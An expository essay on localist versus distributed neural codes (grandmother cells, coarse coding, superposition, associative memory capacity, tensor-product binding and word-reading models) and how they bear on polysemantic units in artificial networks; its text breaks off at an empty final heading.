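# Localist and distributed coding: the debates in neuroscience and connectionism, and what they imply for polysemantic artificial neurons

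## Local, distributed, sparse and superposed codes

A neural code is the relation between the things that a brain or an artificial neural network represents and the activity of its units, which are neurons in a brain and nodes in a network. The oldest dispute about such codes is whether a single unit can represent a single thing, or whether things are represented only by patterns of activity across many units. Neuroscientists have argued about this since around 1970, as have connectionists, the psychologists and computer scientists who model the mind with networks of simple units. Researchers who study artificial networks have since taken up the argument, because many of the units they examine respond to several apparently unrelated things.

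The usual definitions come from Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*. A local representation uses "one computing element for each entity". In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities. The chapter also explains that distributed coding is consistent with the evidence that different parts of the brain do different jobs, contrary to a common misunderstanding. Separate modules may well deal with mental images and sentence structures. The claim is only that, within one module, two different images are two patterns over the same units.

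### The grandmother cell

The term "grandmother cell", which names the extreme case of a local code in the brain, comes from a humorous story that Jerome Lettvin, a neuroscientist at MIT, told his students. In the story, a fictional Russian neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, however she is displayed. He destroys these cells in Portnoy, the hero of Philip Roth's novel, who afterwards understands what a mother is but has no notion of his own. The surgeon then moves on to "grandmother cells". Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, dates the story to 1967 in one place and to about 1969 in another; Roth's novel appeared in 1969, which favours the later year. Even in this story, the local code had many duplicate cells, so losing one or two would not erase the concept of a grandmother.

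Lettvin did not know that the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had already proposed the idea seriously. In a 1967 book, Konorski predicted "gnostic" neurons for faces, hands, emotional expressions and places. He expected the neurons for each category to be grouped in their own field of cortex, so that destroying a field would abolish recognition of that category alone. In Gross's reconstruction, Konorski drew on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's finding that cells in the visual cortex become more selective from stage to stage, the effects of lesions in monkeys, and the selective failures of recognition in brain-damaged patients. Gross's laboratory then reported cells in monkeys that fired selectively to hands and faces.

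In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow proposed five "dogmas" about how the firing of single neurons relates to sensation. One is that the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible. Barlow thought that a single cell could not represent the many dimensions of a percept and that a small number of cells did so together, although readers often take him for a believer in grandmother cells. In 1890 William James had imagined a single "pontifical" cell to which consciousness attaches. Barlow called his own cells "cardinal" because there are more cardinals than popes.

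The term "grandmother cell" never acquired a fixed meaning. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, points out that writers used it both for a cell that responds to *my* grandmother and for one that responds to any grandmother, and that they conflated it with Konorski's gnostic units, although the two ideas do not imply the same mechanism. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, argues that the brain uses grandmother cells widely, but he includes cells for whole categories, such as animals or houses. This thesis is much easier to support than one limited to cells for a particular person's grandmother. Other defenders have looked for something that only a very selective cell could do. Thorpe, in *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations*, suggests that such a cell's spontaneous firing may fall almost to zero, so that a memory could last for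 decades without reactivation.

### Four codes for sixteen coloured shapes

Simon Thorpe devised a concrete example of the alternatives in 1989, and Olah (2023) applies it to artificial networks in *Distributed Representations*. A system has to represent sixteen objects, each combining one of four colours (red, green, blue, black) with one of four shapes (circle, square, triangle, cross). Every unit is either on or off. A later unit reads the code linearly: it multiplies each unit's activity by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. The important properties of each code are the number of units it needs and the groups of objects that such a readout can pick out.

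Thorpe's *local* code has one unit per combination, sixteen in all. The readout can select any group of objects by putting a weight of 1 on their units and 0 on the rest. For example, it can fire for black circles and red triangles but not for black triangles or red circles. Several objects can also be present at once without confusion, since a red circle and a blue square activate only their own two units. Olah uses this code to warn about linear probes, readouts that a researcher trains on a network's activity to find out whether it contains some property. A probe for "red" would succeed here by putting weight on the four units for red objects, yet it seems wrong to say that the code has a feature for red.

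The *semi-local* code has one unit for each colour and one for each shape, eight in all, and a red circle switches on two of them. The readout can select any colour, any shape and any single object. It cannot select black circles and red triangles without also admitting black triangles or red circles. Let *b*, *r*, *c* and *t* be the weights on black, red, circle and triangle, and θ the threshold. Selecting the wanted objects requires *b* + *c* > θ and *r* + *t* > θ, so the four weights add up to more than 2θ. Excluding the unwanted ones requires *b* + *t* ≤ θ and *r* + *c* ≤ θ, so the same four weights add up to at most 2θ, a contradiction.

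Hinton and colleagues made this point with a miniature language in which *wig* and *leg* are words but *weg* and *lig* are not. No set of weights on single-letter units will make a decision unit fire only for the words. One unit per word would solve the problem, but so would the less drastic step of adding a few units for letter pairs such as *wi* and *le*.

The semi-local code also fails to show which features belong to which object when two objects appear together. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem. Oram (2002) describes four populations of neurons that signal red, blue, square and triangle. A red square beside a blue triangle activates all four, and so does a red triangle beside a blue square.

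In the *semi-distributed* code, no single unit stands for a colour or a shape, and six units are enough for the sixteen objects. Units A, B and C carry the colour: A and B together mean green, A and C red, B and C blue, and all three black. Units D, E and F carry the shape in the same way, with D and E together meaning square. The readout can still find green with weights of +1 on A and B and −1 on C, which give a sum of 2 for green and at most 1 for every other colour.

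The *highly distributed* code has only four units and gives each object a different one of their sixteen possible on-off patterns. The readout can pick out any single object but few useful groups. If patterns are assigned to objects arbitrarily, it can pick out the four red objects as a group in only about one case in twenty.

Sixteen objects form 65,536 possible groups, counting the empty one and the full one, and simple combinatorics gives the number that a single linear readout can select under each code:

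| Code | Units needed | Units on for one object | Groups a linear readout can select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 1 | 65,536 |
| Semi-local | 8 | 2 | 6,902 |
| Semi-distributed (six-unit version) | 6 | 4 to 6 | 6,902 |
| Highly distributed | 4 | 0 to 4 | 1,882 |

The six-unit code uses two fewer units than the semi-local code and, when only one object is in view, loses nothing that a linear readout could use. With two objects in view, however, it can become ambiguous. A green object switches on A and B, a red one switches on A and C, and the two together produce the pattern for black.

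### Composition and superposition

Olah argues that codes can reduce the number of units through two different strategies, and that arranging the four codes on one scale from local to distributed, with fewer units and more of them on at each step, hides this difference. The semi-local code uses *composition*, representing an object as a combination of independent features, here a colour and a shape. The highly distributed code uses *superposition*, representing more items than it has units by letting their patterns overlap. It has no separate features for "red" and "circle" and, like the local code, represents each coloured shape as an unrelated item. The semi-distributed code uses both strategies, since colour and shape still combine freely while the four colours overlap on three units.

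The two strategies compete because a set of *m* on-off units has only 2<sup>m</sup> possible patterns. If *n* features can occur in any combination, each of the 2<sup>n</sup> combinations needs its own pattern, so *n* cannot exceed *m*. If the items never occur together, each needs only one pattern, so the units can represent 2<sup>m</sup> items, although recovering them requires a nonlinear readout. Twenty units can therefore represent either twenty freely combining features or about a million mutually exclusive items.

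Most interesting cases lie in between. Many features exclude one another and only a few are present at any moment, so most combinations never occur, and their patterns can be used to represent something else. By the same count, twenty units could represent up to 184 features if at most three can be on at once, and every three units added after that roughly double the number. Olah connects this with compressed sensing, the mathematical study of when a vector with few non-zero entries can be recovered from a small number of measurements. Its results suggest that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons if there is a fixed limit on how many features are active together.

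The count gives only an upper limit on what the patterns could hold. A network may not learn such a code, and a simple readout may not be able to use it. Olah offers the argument as an informal note and claims no novelty for it. Dissatisfaction with the single scale is older. In *Local versus distributed*, Spratling (2005) had already called the two terms a poor description of neural coding strategies and asked for a better taxonomy. But distinguishing composition from superposition does correct a habit of crediting distributed codes in general with both generalisation to new cases and room for more features than units. Composition provides the first benefit and superposition the second, and a system can have more of one only by having less of the other.

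### Local for which things?

The semi-local code is local for colours and for shapes, but distributed for coloured shapes, because each object activates two units and each unit is active for four objects. The same units can therefore form a local or a distributed code, depending on which things they are taken to represent.

Plaut and McClelland made the same observation in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010) about the interactive activation model, a connectionist model of reading from 1981. Its bottom layer has units for the strokes that make up letters, in each of four positions. The middle layer has a unit for each letter in each position, and the top layer has a unit for each word. When the word *time* appears, four letter units become active, and each also becomes active for other words with that letter in that position. The letter layer is therefore local for letters and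 distributed for words. Psychologists usually call the model localist because of its top layer.

We therefore can't say whether the brain uses local codes until we specify the entities being coded. A neuron that responds to every face and to nothing else is local for the category "face" but not for individual people. Roy would count it as a grandmother cell, but Lettvin's surgeon would not.

### Sparseness, perplexity and what a unit codes for

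"Sparse" means that few responses occur, which can be measured per unit or per stimulus. *Lifetime sparseness* measures how few of the stimuli make a given unit respond, and *population sparseness* measures how few of the units respond to a given stimulus. Suppose an experimenter tests ten units on ten pictures and sees ten responses among the hundred pairings. If each unit responds to a different picture, every unit responds to a tenth of the pictures and every picture activates a tenth of the units. If all ten units respond to the same picture, each unit still responds to only one picture in ten, but that picture activates the whole population and the other nine activate nothing. If one unit responds to all ten pictures and the rest stay silent, every picture activates a tenth of the units, but no unit is selective.

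The two averages always agree because both count the same responses in the same grid, but the responses can be spread very differently across units than across pictures. Experimenters who record one neuron at a time measure lifetime sparseness, and they cannot infer population sparseness from it without assumptions about how the neurons' responses are related.

Neither measure captures whether the things that drive a unit have anything in common. In the semi-local code, the unit for red responds to four of the sixteen objects, all of them red. A unit in another code could respond to a red circle, a green cross, a blue square and a black triangle, and its sparseness would be identical. Plaut and McClelland use the term *perplexity* for the degree to which the things a neuron responds to are unrelated, and they call a neuron's response "multiplex" if it responds to several apparently unrelated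 entities. Their example of a code that is both sparse and multiplex comes from the rodent hippocampus, a structure important for memory and navigation. A neuron there may be active when the animal is in one spot of one enclosure and in a completely different spot of another, even when the two enclosures are very similar.

The word "apparently" makes that definition depend partly on which relations the observer can recognise. A unit that responds to rusting iron, burning candles and breathing animals will seem multiplex to anyone who does not know that all three involve oxidation. Sparseness, by contrast, can be measured by counting once one has fixed a response threshold and a set of stimuli.

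In a 2009 defence of grandmother cells, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that the critical question is whether a neuron *codes for* more than one thing, not whether it *responds to* more than one. He did not define coding. Plaut and McClelland plausibly interpret him to mean that a unit codes for something if the system's knowledge of that thing sits in the connections into and out of that unit. In the reading model, the input *blur* strongly activates the unit for *blur* and partly activates the unit for *blue*, because the words share letters. The unit for *blue* responds to both words but codes only for *blue*, because its connections hold the model's knowledge that *blue* is a word. Deleting the unit for *time* removes the model's knowledge that *time* is a word but leaves its knowledge of every other word intact.

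Recording therefore gives evidence about a unit's responses, but evidence about coding in this sense has to come from other methods, such as removing the unit. Most of the data on single neurons in brains are recordings. Plaut and McClelland add that recordings are limited even as evidence about responses, because no one can establish that a neuron responds to only one thing without testing it on all possible things. An experimenter can only estimate how sparse the neuron's responses are within the sample of stimuli.

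### Polysemantic units

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in an artificial network that responds to several apparently unrelated features, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers have found single units in image-recognition networks that respond to both poetry and dice. Plaut and McClelland call this kind of response multiplex. Unit A in the six-unit code is a simple example, because it comes on for green, red and black objects.

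Polysemantic units are an obstacle for interpretability researchers, who try to work out what computation a trained network performs. If each unit stood for one feature, they could label the units and trace how one affects the next. With polysemantic units they have to find the features some other way, and how hard that is depends on why the units are polysemantic. In the easier case, the network has no more features than units but represents each feature as a direction across several units, so rotating the axes would give every feature its own axis. Olah regards this as a trivial sense of "distributed". Superposition is harder to deal with because the network has more features than units, so no rotation can give each feature its own axis. "Toy Models of Superposition", published in 2022 by Olah and colleagues at Anthropic, showed small networks using superposition when features are sparse.

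The old distinctions matter here because they bear on whether a network has features to find. If a network builds its representations from features, thirty features can account for about a billion combinations, and a person can hope to understand the network by understanding those thirty. This holds even if the features overlap on fewer than thirty units, provided that someone can separate them. If the network instead uses something like Thorpe's highly distributed code for a billion unrelated items, no description of the code is shorter than a list of every item and its pattern of activity.

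Researchers on artificial networks have an advantage over neurophysiologists in settling such questions, because they can record every unit at once on as many inputs as they like, and can delete any unit and observe what changes. They still cannot test all possible inputs. A list of the inputs that activate a unit also doesn't establish what the unit codes for, since it may include inputs that the unit responds to but doesn't code for, as the unit for *blue* does with *blur*.

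## Coarse coding and superposed memories in early neural networks

Connectionists had reasons for letting one unit respond to many things long before researchers saw polysemantic neurons as a problem. The best-known is a geometrical argument, in the 1986 chapter by Hinton and colleagues, that broadly tuned units can locate something more accurately than the same number of narrowly tuned ones. *Value Cell Encoding Strategies* (Sullins, 1985) had already treated overlapping receptive fields, the ranges of stimuli that activate each unit, as a way to save cells. Connectionists also used the word "superposition" for storing many patterns in one set of connections and for keeping several patterns active at once in one set of units, before researchers applied it to features in artificial networks.

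### Accuracy from coarse units

Suppose a group of on-off units has to represent the position of a dot in a plane. Hinton and colleagues define the accuracy of a code as the number of different patterns that the units go through as the dot moves a standard distance. A local code divides the plane into a grid of small zones that do not overlap, with a unit for each. A grid of 1,024 units has 32 rows and 32 columns, so a dot that crosses the plane produces only 32 different patterns. In *k* dimensions, the accuracy of a grid grows only as the *k*th root of the number of units *n*.

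Coarse coding uses larger, overlapping circular zones scattered at random. A unit is on whenever the dot is inside its zone, so a single dot activates many units. The pattern of active units changes each time the dot enters or leaves a zone, so the accuracy is twice the number of zones on the dot's path. A straight path passes through every zone whose centre lies within one radius *r* of it. In a plane, those centres lie in a strip of width 2*r*. In three dimensions, they lie in a cylinder whose cross-section has an area proportional to *r*². In *k* dimensions, the cross-section has *k* − 1 dimensions and a size proportional to *r*<sup>*k*−1</sup>. The number of centres in this region is proportional to both the size of the cross-section and *n*, so the accuracy is proportional to *nr*<sup>*k*−1</sup>.

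The table gives the accuracy for a million units in a space whose sides have length 1, ignoring what happens at the edges.

| Dimensions | Accuracy grows as | Grid of separate zones | Coarse zones, *r* = 0.1 | Coarse zones, *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *n* | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 2 | *nr* | 1,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| 6 | *nr*<sup>5</sup> | 10 | about 105 | about 3,370 |

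In one dimension, the radius doesn't affect the accuracy, because a zone has two ends however long it is. The factor of two over the grid arises only because neighbouring cells in a grid share a boundary. In a plane, doubling the radius doubles the accuracy. Hinton and colleagues count six dimensions for a short edge in three-dimensional space, and in six dimensions doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 32.

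The same formula gives the number of units that coarse coding saves at a fixed accuracy. In Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, three overlapping arrays of large cells replace one fine grid in a plane. Each large cell is three fine cells wide, so each array needs a ninth as many units as the grid, and the three together need a third. Hinton also uses this result to suggest another reason why receptive fields in the visual system get larger further from the retina. Large fields could equally serve to pinpoint a feature's position, though most neuroscientists take them as a sign that the neurons respond to the feature wherever it appears. The geometry shows that Hinton's explanation is possible, but not which explanation is right.

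### What coarse coding costs

Resolution, as distinct from accuracy, is how close together two items can be before the code fails to separate them. Take a row of units in which unit *j* is on for any dot between positions *j* − 2 and *j* + 2. Dots at positions 10 and 14 switch on units 8 to 16. Adding a third dot at 11, 12 or 13 changes nothing, so two dots cannot be distinguished from three. If the dots are at 10 and 16, unit 13 stays off, and any third dot between them would switch it on. Hinton and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that receptive fields should be about as wide as the spacing between features that are present together. If each unit's activity instead reflects the number of dots in its field, the code can handle a few closer neighbours, but not many.

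Coarse coding therefore works only when few features are present at once. An on-off unit carries the most information, one bit, when it is on half the time, and only about 0.08 bits when it is on one time in a hundred. Most units in a fine grid are nearly always off, and coarse coding helps by making them active more often. If features are so dense that the units are already on about half the time, wider fields can only make the code worse.

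Coarse coding also limits what the next stage can do with the code. Neighbouring dots activate nearly the same units and so have nearly the same effects. This helps if the right response to a dot is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours, but is a handicap otherwise. The condition usually holds in spatial tasks at a fine enough scale.

Hinton and colleagues nevertheless extended the idea to a case that looks hopeless for it, the link between a word's spelling and its meaning. Words with similar spellings seldom have similar meanings. In their scheme a unit's receptive field is a set of words, such as all four-letter words with a certain beginning. The unit sends input to every semantic feature that occurs in the meaning of any word in its set, and a semantic feature comes on only if every active word-set unit supports it. Let each word activate *u* word-set units, let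 each set contain *w* words, and let a given semantic feature occur in a proportion *p* of all meanings. The probability that a wrong feature comes on is then

[1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*w*−1</sup>]<sup>*u*</sup>.

With *u* = 40 and *w* = 160, there are four times as many words as word-set units. The probability that a wrong semantic feature comes on is about 0.00012 if each feature occurs in 1% of meanings, but practically 1 if each occurs in 10%. So units can respond to many words with unrelated meanings without causing errors, as long as the semantic features are sparse. The calculation treats the words in a set as independent draws and leaves out fine-tuning of the weights, which would improve performance.

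### Many patterns in the same weights

A distributed memory stores its contents in the connections between units. The units hold one pattern at a time, and the others exist only in that the connection strengths let the network re-create each one from a part of it. Each connection helps store many patterns, so no particular memory is stored in a single place in the network.

The standard example is the network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. It has *N* units with values of +1 or −1, and every unit has a connection to every other. To store a pattern, one multiplies the values of each pair of units and adds the product to the connection between them. For recall, each unit adds up the values of the other units, weighted by its connections, and takes the sign of the sum. Suppose the network is in a stored pattern A, with values *a<sub>i</sub>*. The sum that reaches unit *i*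 is

(*N* − 1)*a<sub>i</sub>* + Σ<sub>B</sub> *b<sub>i</sub>* Σ<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> *b<sub>j</sub>a<sub>j</sub>*,

where B runs over all the other stored patterns. The first term is the signal, which pushes the unit towards its correct value. The rest is cross-talk from the other patterns.

Cross-talk can destroy a memory in a network of just six units. Suppose pattern A is +1 on every unit, B is −1 on units 1 and 2 and +1 elsewhere, and C is −1 on units 1 and 3 and +1 elsewhere. When the network is in pattern A, the signal at unit 1 is 5. B contributes −3, so with A and B stored the sum is 2 and the unit keeps its value. Storing C adds another −3, which lowers the sum to −1, so unit 1 flips and A is no longer stable. If B and C had each matched A on exactly half of the units, making them orthogonal to A, each would have contributed only −1 and unit 1 would have kept its value.

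Random patterns are nearly orthogonal when *N* is large, but their small overlaps add up. With *P* patterns, the cross-talk is a sum of about *PN* random terms of +1 or −1, so its typical size is √(*PN*), while the signal is about *N*. The cross-talk becomes a problem when *P* reaches some fraction of *N*. In *Neural Distributed Autoassociative Memories* (2017), Gritsenko, Rachkovskij and colleagues collect the known limits, which depend on what counts as success. A large network can store about 0.14*N* patterns if a few wrong units in each are acceptable. The limit is *N*/(2 ln *N*) if some patterns may fail but the rest must be recalled exactly, and *N*/(4 ln *N*) if every pattern must be recalled exactly. For a thousand units, these limits are about 140, 72 and 36 patterns.

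Sparse patterns greatly raise the number. Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969), in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, had proposed a simpler device as an improvement on the hologram, then a popular model of memory. In the version that links one group of units to another, each connection is either absent or present. Storage creates a connection between an input unit and an output unit when both are active together, and further storage does not change it. An output unit fires if every active input unit connects to it.

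Cross-talk here means that extra units become active. Suppose the memory links inputs 1 and 2 to outputs *a* and *b*, inputs 1 and 3 to outputs *c* and *d*, and inputs 2 and 4 to outputs *c* and *e*. When inputs 1 and 2 are active again, *a* and *b* fire correctly. But *c* also fires, because it gained a connection from input 1 when the second pair was stored and one from input 2 when the third was.

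To find the capacity, let *M* of the *N* units in each group be active in every pattern. Storing one pair makes about *M*² of the *N*² connections present. The memory works best when half of all connections are present, which happens after about 0.69 × *N*²/*M*² pairs (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). An output unit that should stay silent then fires with probability (½)<sup>*M*</sup>. Setting *M* to log<sub>2</sub> *N* keeps the expected number of wrongly active units at about one. In a large memory, each connection then stores about 0.69 bits.

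With 1,024 units in each group and ten active per pattern, the formula gives about 7,270 pairs, roughly fifty times as many as the 143 patterns of a dense Hopfield network with 1,024 units. But a pattern with ten active units out of 1,024 contains only 78 bits, compared with 1,024 for a dense pattern, so the sparse memory stores only about four times as much information in total. *A Massively Parallel Associative Memory Based on Sparse Neural Networks* (2013) puts the best figures at 0.68 bits per bit of memory for the Willshaw network and 0.14 for Hopfield's, with the Willshaw figure halved when a pattern is used to recall itself rather than a partner.

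The gain comes mainly from the sparse patterns and owes little to the all-or-none connections. In *A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories*, Gripon, Heusel and colleagues (2015) analysed three memories with different storage rules and found that each can store on the order of *N*²/(log *N*)² patterns when about log *N* units are active in each pattern. It does matter that inactive units have the value 0. They cite an earlier analysis of a Hopfield network whose inactive units have the value −1, in which the guaranteed capacity falls as the numbers of active and inactive units become more unequal.

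These results assume random patterns that use every unit about equally often, and *Competitive learning to generate sparse representations for associative memory* (2023) stresses that the Willshaw capacity depends on this assumption. Real items resemble one another, and Hinton and colleagues considered the resulting overlap an advantage. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the weight changes also affect the similar pattern for gorillas, so the network generalizes the fact to them. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions, the new weight changes cancel the earlier ones for the features that apes share, and liking onions becomes specific to chimpanzees. When items are unrelated, the same process only causes interference.

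### Several patterns active at once

A Hopfield network settles into one stored pattern at a time, but some connectionist models needed a working memory that held several items at once in the same units. In *Scaling Properties of Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories*, Rosenfeld and Touretzky worked out how many items such a memory can hold. Each symbol has its own arbitrary subset of the units. Storing a symbol means switching on all its units, and a symbol counts as present if all its units are on. As the memory fills up, some symbol that was never stored will eventually have all its units on. They call such a symbol a "ghost". In the six-unit code for coloured shapes, black is a ghost when a green object and a red one appear together.

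If each of *N* units belongs to each symbol's pattern with probability *s*, the probability that a given absent symbol is a ghost after *k* others have been stored is

[1 − *s*(1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>]<sup>*N*</sup>.

The best choice of *s* is 1/(*k* + 1), and the vocabulary size can then grow exponentially with *N*/*k*. Rosenfeld and Touretzky checked this against DCPS, a rule-following system that Touretzky and Hinton had built from simple units. Its memory used 2,000 units to represent a vocabulary of 15,625 symbols, each with a pattern of about 28 units. It could hold 48 symbols at once before the chance of any ghost exceeded 1%, close to the 51 that the formula gives for random patterns. A local code would have needed 15,625 units but could have held all the symbols at once.

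Ghosts become rare if one adds units or stores fewer symbols, but the binding problem from the example of coloured shapes remains however many units there are. When several patterns are active in the same units, their sum no longer indicates which parts belonged together. Christoph von der Malsburg, a physicist and neuroscientist, called this the *superposition catastrophe* and proposed that neurons mark the grouping by firing in synchrony. In later simulations by Bowers and colleagues, networks trained to hold several words at once avoided the catastrophe by learning units that each stood for one word.

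### Binding by tensor products

Hinton and colleagues suggested giving each role in a structure its own group of units, so that one group holds whoever does the liking and another holds whatever is liked. Alternatively, the network could combine each item with its role into a new pattern and add up the new patterns. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky gave this proposal a general mathematical form called the *tensor product*. Each item, or filler, and each role is a list of numbers. Multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role binds the two and produces a table.

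Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, illustrate the need for binding with a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. Let the duck be (1, 1) and the capybara (1, −1). Simply adding them gives (2, 0) for both scenes. Now let the role "above" be (1, 1) and the role "below" (1, −1). With one row for each number in the filler, the bindings for the first scene are

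- duck above: (1, 1) and (1, 1)
- capybara below: (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

and their sum has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2). For the capybara on the duck, the sum has the rows (2, 0) and (0, −2), so the two scenes now differ. To find out who is above, one multiplies each row by the pattern for "above", adds up the results within the row and divides by two. The first scene gives (1, 1), the duck, and the second gives (1, −1), the capybara.

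Binding takes more units than the plain sum, four instead of two in the example. In general, if fillers use *F* units and roles use *R* units, the scheme needs *F* × *R* units, and exact recovery requires at least as many role units as there are roles. With 100 filler units and 10 role units, that makes 1,000. Each time the structure becomes a filler in a larger structure, the number is multiplied by 10 again. The catastrophe can also still occur with binding, because adding the tables for the two scenes gives the same result as adding the table for a duck on a duck to the table for a capybara on a capybara.

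Wattenberg and Viégas describe an alternative that keeps the number of units fixed. A network can transform each item with a matrix specific to its role and add the results, so that "duck above" and "duck below" become two nearly orthogonal directions in the same space. The same units then carry twice as many features, so interference grows and the readout is approximate.

### The older senses and the modern one

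Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, give the modern sense of superposition a linear form. The network has more features than units, and its activity is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. To read a feature's strength, one takes the inner product of the activity with that feature's direction. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of feature *i* and *v<sub>i</sub>* its direction, with length 1, the result is

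*x<sub>i</sub>* + Σ<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> *x<sub>j</sub>*⟨*v<sub>j</sub>*, *v<sub>i</sub>*⟩.

Like the sum in the Hopfield network, this is a signal plus cross-talk that depends on the overlaps between patterns. The overlaps cannot all be zero when there are more patterns than dimensions, because a *d*-dimensional space has at most *d* mutually orthogonal directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses a classical lower bound on the largest overlap between *n* directions in *d* dimensions, √((*n* − *d*)/(*d*(*n* − 1))). The bound is ½ for three directions in a plane and about 0.095 for a thousand directions in a hundred dimensions.

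Sparsity keeps the sum of these overlaps small. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by representing red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If at most two colours are present, the position in the plane determines their amounts. If all three are present in full, they cancel, so white has the same position as black. For well-spread directions, they prove that a simple readout can identify any set of up to on the order of √*d* active features. If the features are active at random, it can identify up to on the order of *d*/log *n* of them with high probability. The theory of compressed sensing allows for more elaborate readouts.

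| Sense | What overlaps | What has to be sparse | What shares a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse coding | Receptive fields | Items present at once | Similar items |
| Overlaid weights | Changes to the connections | Active units in each pattern, for a high capacity | Any patterns, related or not |
| Overlaid activity | Patterns of the items present | Items present at once | Arbitrary symbols |
| Modern superposition | Directions of features, more numerous than the units | Features active at once | Often unrelated features |

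The last three rows share the same mathematics of interference, but their capacities are not interchangeable. The network in the Willshaw example stores 7,270 pairs in about a million connections and recalls them one at a time, so this figure doesn't provide an estimate of how many features 1,024 units can represent in their activity. "Sparse" also has two meanings here. A Willshaw memory needs patterns with few active units, whereas modern superposition needs few active features, and a single feature's direction may involve every unit.

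The memory that Rosenfeld and Touretzky analysed is the closest ancestor of the modern sense. It has more symbols than units, few symbols present at once, and patterns unrelated to the symbols' meanings. They also called it "coarse-coded", though they distinguished it from the spatial kind. Similar patterns for two symbols are a nuisance in their memory, whereas in Hinton's spatial version, similar patterns for neighbouring positions allow the next stage to generalise. The formula *nr*<sup>*k*−1</sup> applies only to the spatial version because it requires a radius and a distance between the things represented, so it can't explain why a unit responds to both poetry and dice.

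As the oxidation example suggests, a single unit's responses may not reveal which kind of code it belongs to, but the rest of the population is more informative. In a spatial coarse code, two neighbouring positions that share one unit usually share most of their units. In a random code like that of DCPS, where each symbol activates 28 of 2,000 units, two symbols share 0.4 units on average, so a pair that shares one unit rarely shares many others.

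## Models of word reading and the dispute over localist units

Reading is a convenient task for comparing local and distributed codes because everyone agrees on the entities involved, letters and words, and because people can read strings they have never seen before. Connectionists have built models of reading with each kind of code.

### One unit per word

In *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception*, McClelland and Rumelhart (1981) tried to explain why people identify a briefly shown letter more accurately when it is part of a word. In a 1969 experiment by Gerald Reicher, people saw a word, an unpronounceable string or a single letter, followed by a mask, and then chose between two letters for one position. When they had seen a word, either letter would complete a word, so knowing vocabulary did not help them guess. They still chose more accurately with words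 than with strings or even single letters.

The model has a unit for each of 1,179 four-letter words, above its units for strokes and letters. Its designers set the strengths of the connections by hand. The model describes a letter by 14 strokes, each present or absent. Each stroke whose presence or absence matches a letter adds 0.005 to the input of that letter's unit, and each mismatch subtracts 0.15. If the input is a clear view of TIME, the unit for an initial T receives 14 × 0.005 = 0.07. The unit for a letter that differs from T in one stroke receives 13 × 0.005 − 0.15 = −0.085 and stays off.

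Each active letter unit then excites the words that have this letter in this position, with a weight of 0.07, and inhibits all other words, with a weight of 0.04. If the four letter units were fully active, the word units would receive the following inputs from them:

| Word unit | Letters shared with TIME | Net input from the letters |
|---|---|---|
| *time* | 4 | 0.28 |
| *tide* | 3 | 0.17 |
| *take* | 2 | 0.06 |
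| *talk* | 1 | −0.05 |
| *work* | 0 | −0.16 |

At first, *tide* and *take* become active along with *time*. But active word units inhibit one another with a weight of 0.21, and the activity of *time* grows fastest. *Time* also excites its four letters in return, with a weight of 0.30. With a resting level of zero, the model's equations give a final activity of about 0.81 for the letters and about 0.76 for *time*, where 1 is the maximum. *Tide* then receives 0.14 from the letters and loses 0.16 to *time*, so it stays inactive. Without the feedback from *time*, the letters would level off at 0.5. This extra letter activity is the model's explanation for Reicher's result.

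People also see letters better in pronounceable strings that are not words, such as MAVE. The model has no unit for *mave*, but the units for words such as *gave*, *save* and *make* become partly active and together support its letters. So a model with one unit per word can process new strings through a pattern of activity over many word units.

McClelland and Rumelhart did not claim that their units correspond to single neurons. McClelland later acknowledged that the model failed to account for some data that earlier, simpler models captured easily.

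### Reading without word units

In 1989, Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland published a model that pronounces written words but has no units for individual words. It has 400 units for spelling, 460 for pronunciation and 200 hidden units between them. The network started with random connection strengths and learned from about 2,900 one-syllable words. After each attempt, the backpropagation algorithm compared the network's pronunciation with the correct one and adjusted every connection slightly to reduce the error.

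Such a network generalises because similar spellings activate similar patterns. The new string *blap* shares letters with *black* and *clap*, so it activates many of the same hidden units and tends to produce the same sounds. The network can also use the same connections to learn exceptions, such as *pint*, which does not rhyme with *mint*.

The 1989 model pronounced nearly all of its training words correctly but was much worse than people at pronouncing new letter strings. In 1996, Plaut, McClelland and two colleagues traced this weakness to how the model coded its input and output. Each spelling unit responded to many different triples of letters, so what the network learned about a letter in one context carried over poorly to others. Their new model gave each letter or common letter group its own unit, with separate sets of units for the beginning, vowel and end of the syllable, and coded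 sounds the same way. It read new strings about as well as people do.

Composition helps the network pronounce *blap*, because it can reuse what it knows about the parts. This success is usually credited to distributed representation. The model is distributed for words, but its input and output are local for letter groups and sounds, and generalisation improved when the modellers made them so. The 2001 reading model by Max Coltheart and colleagues is localist, and it also pronounces new words, using hand-built units that link letter groups to sounds.

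### Page's manifesto

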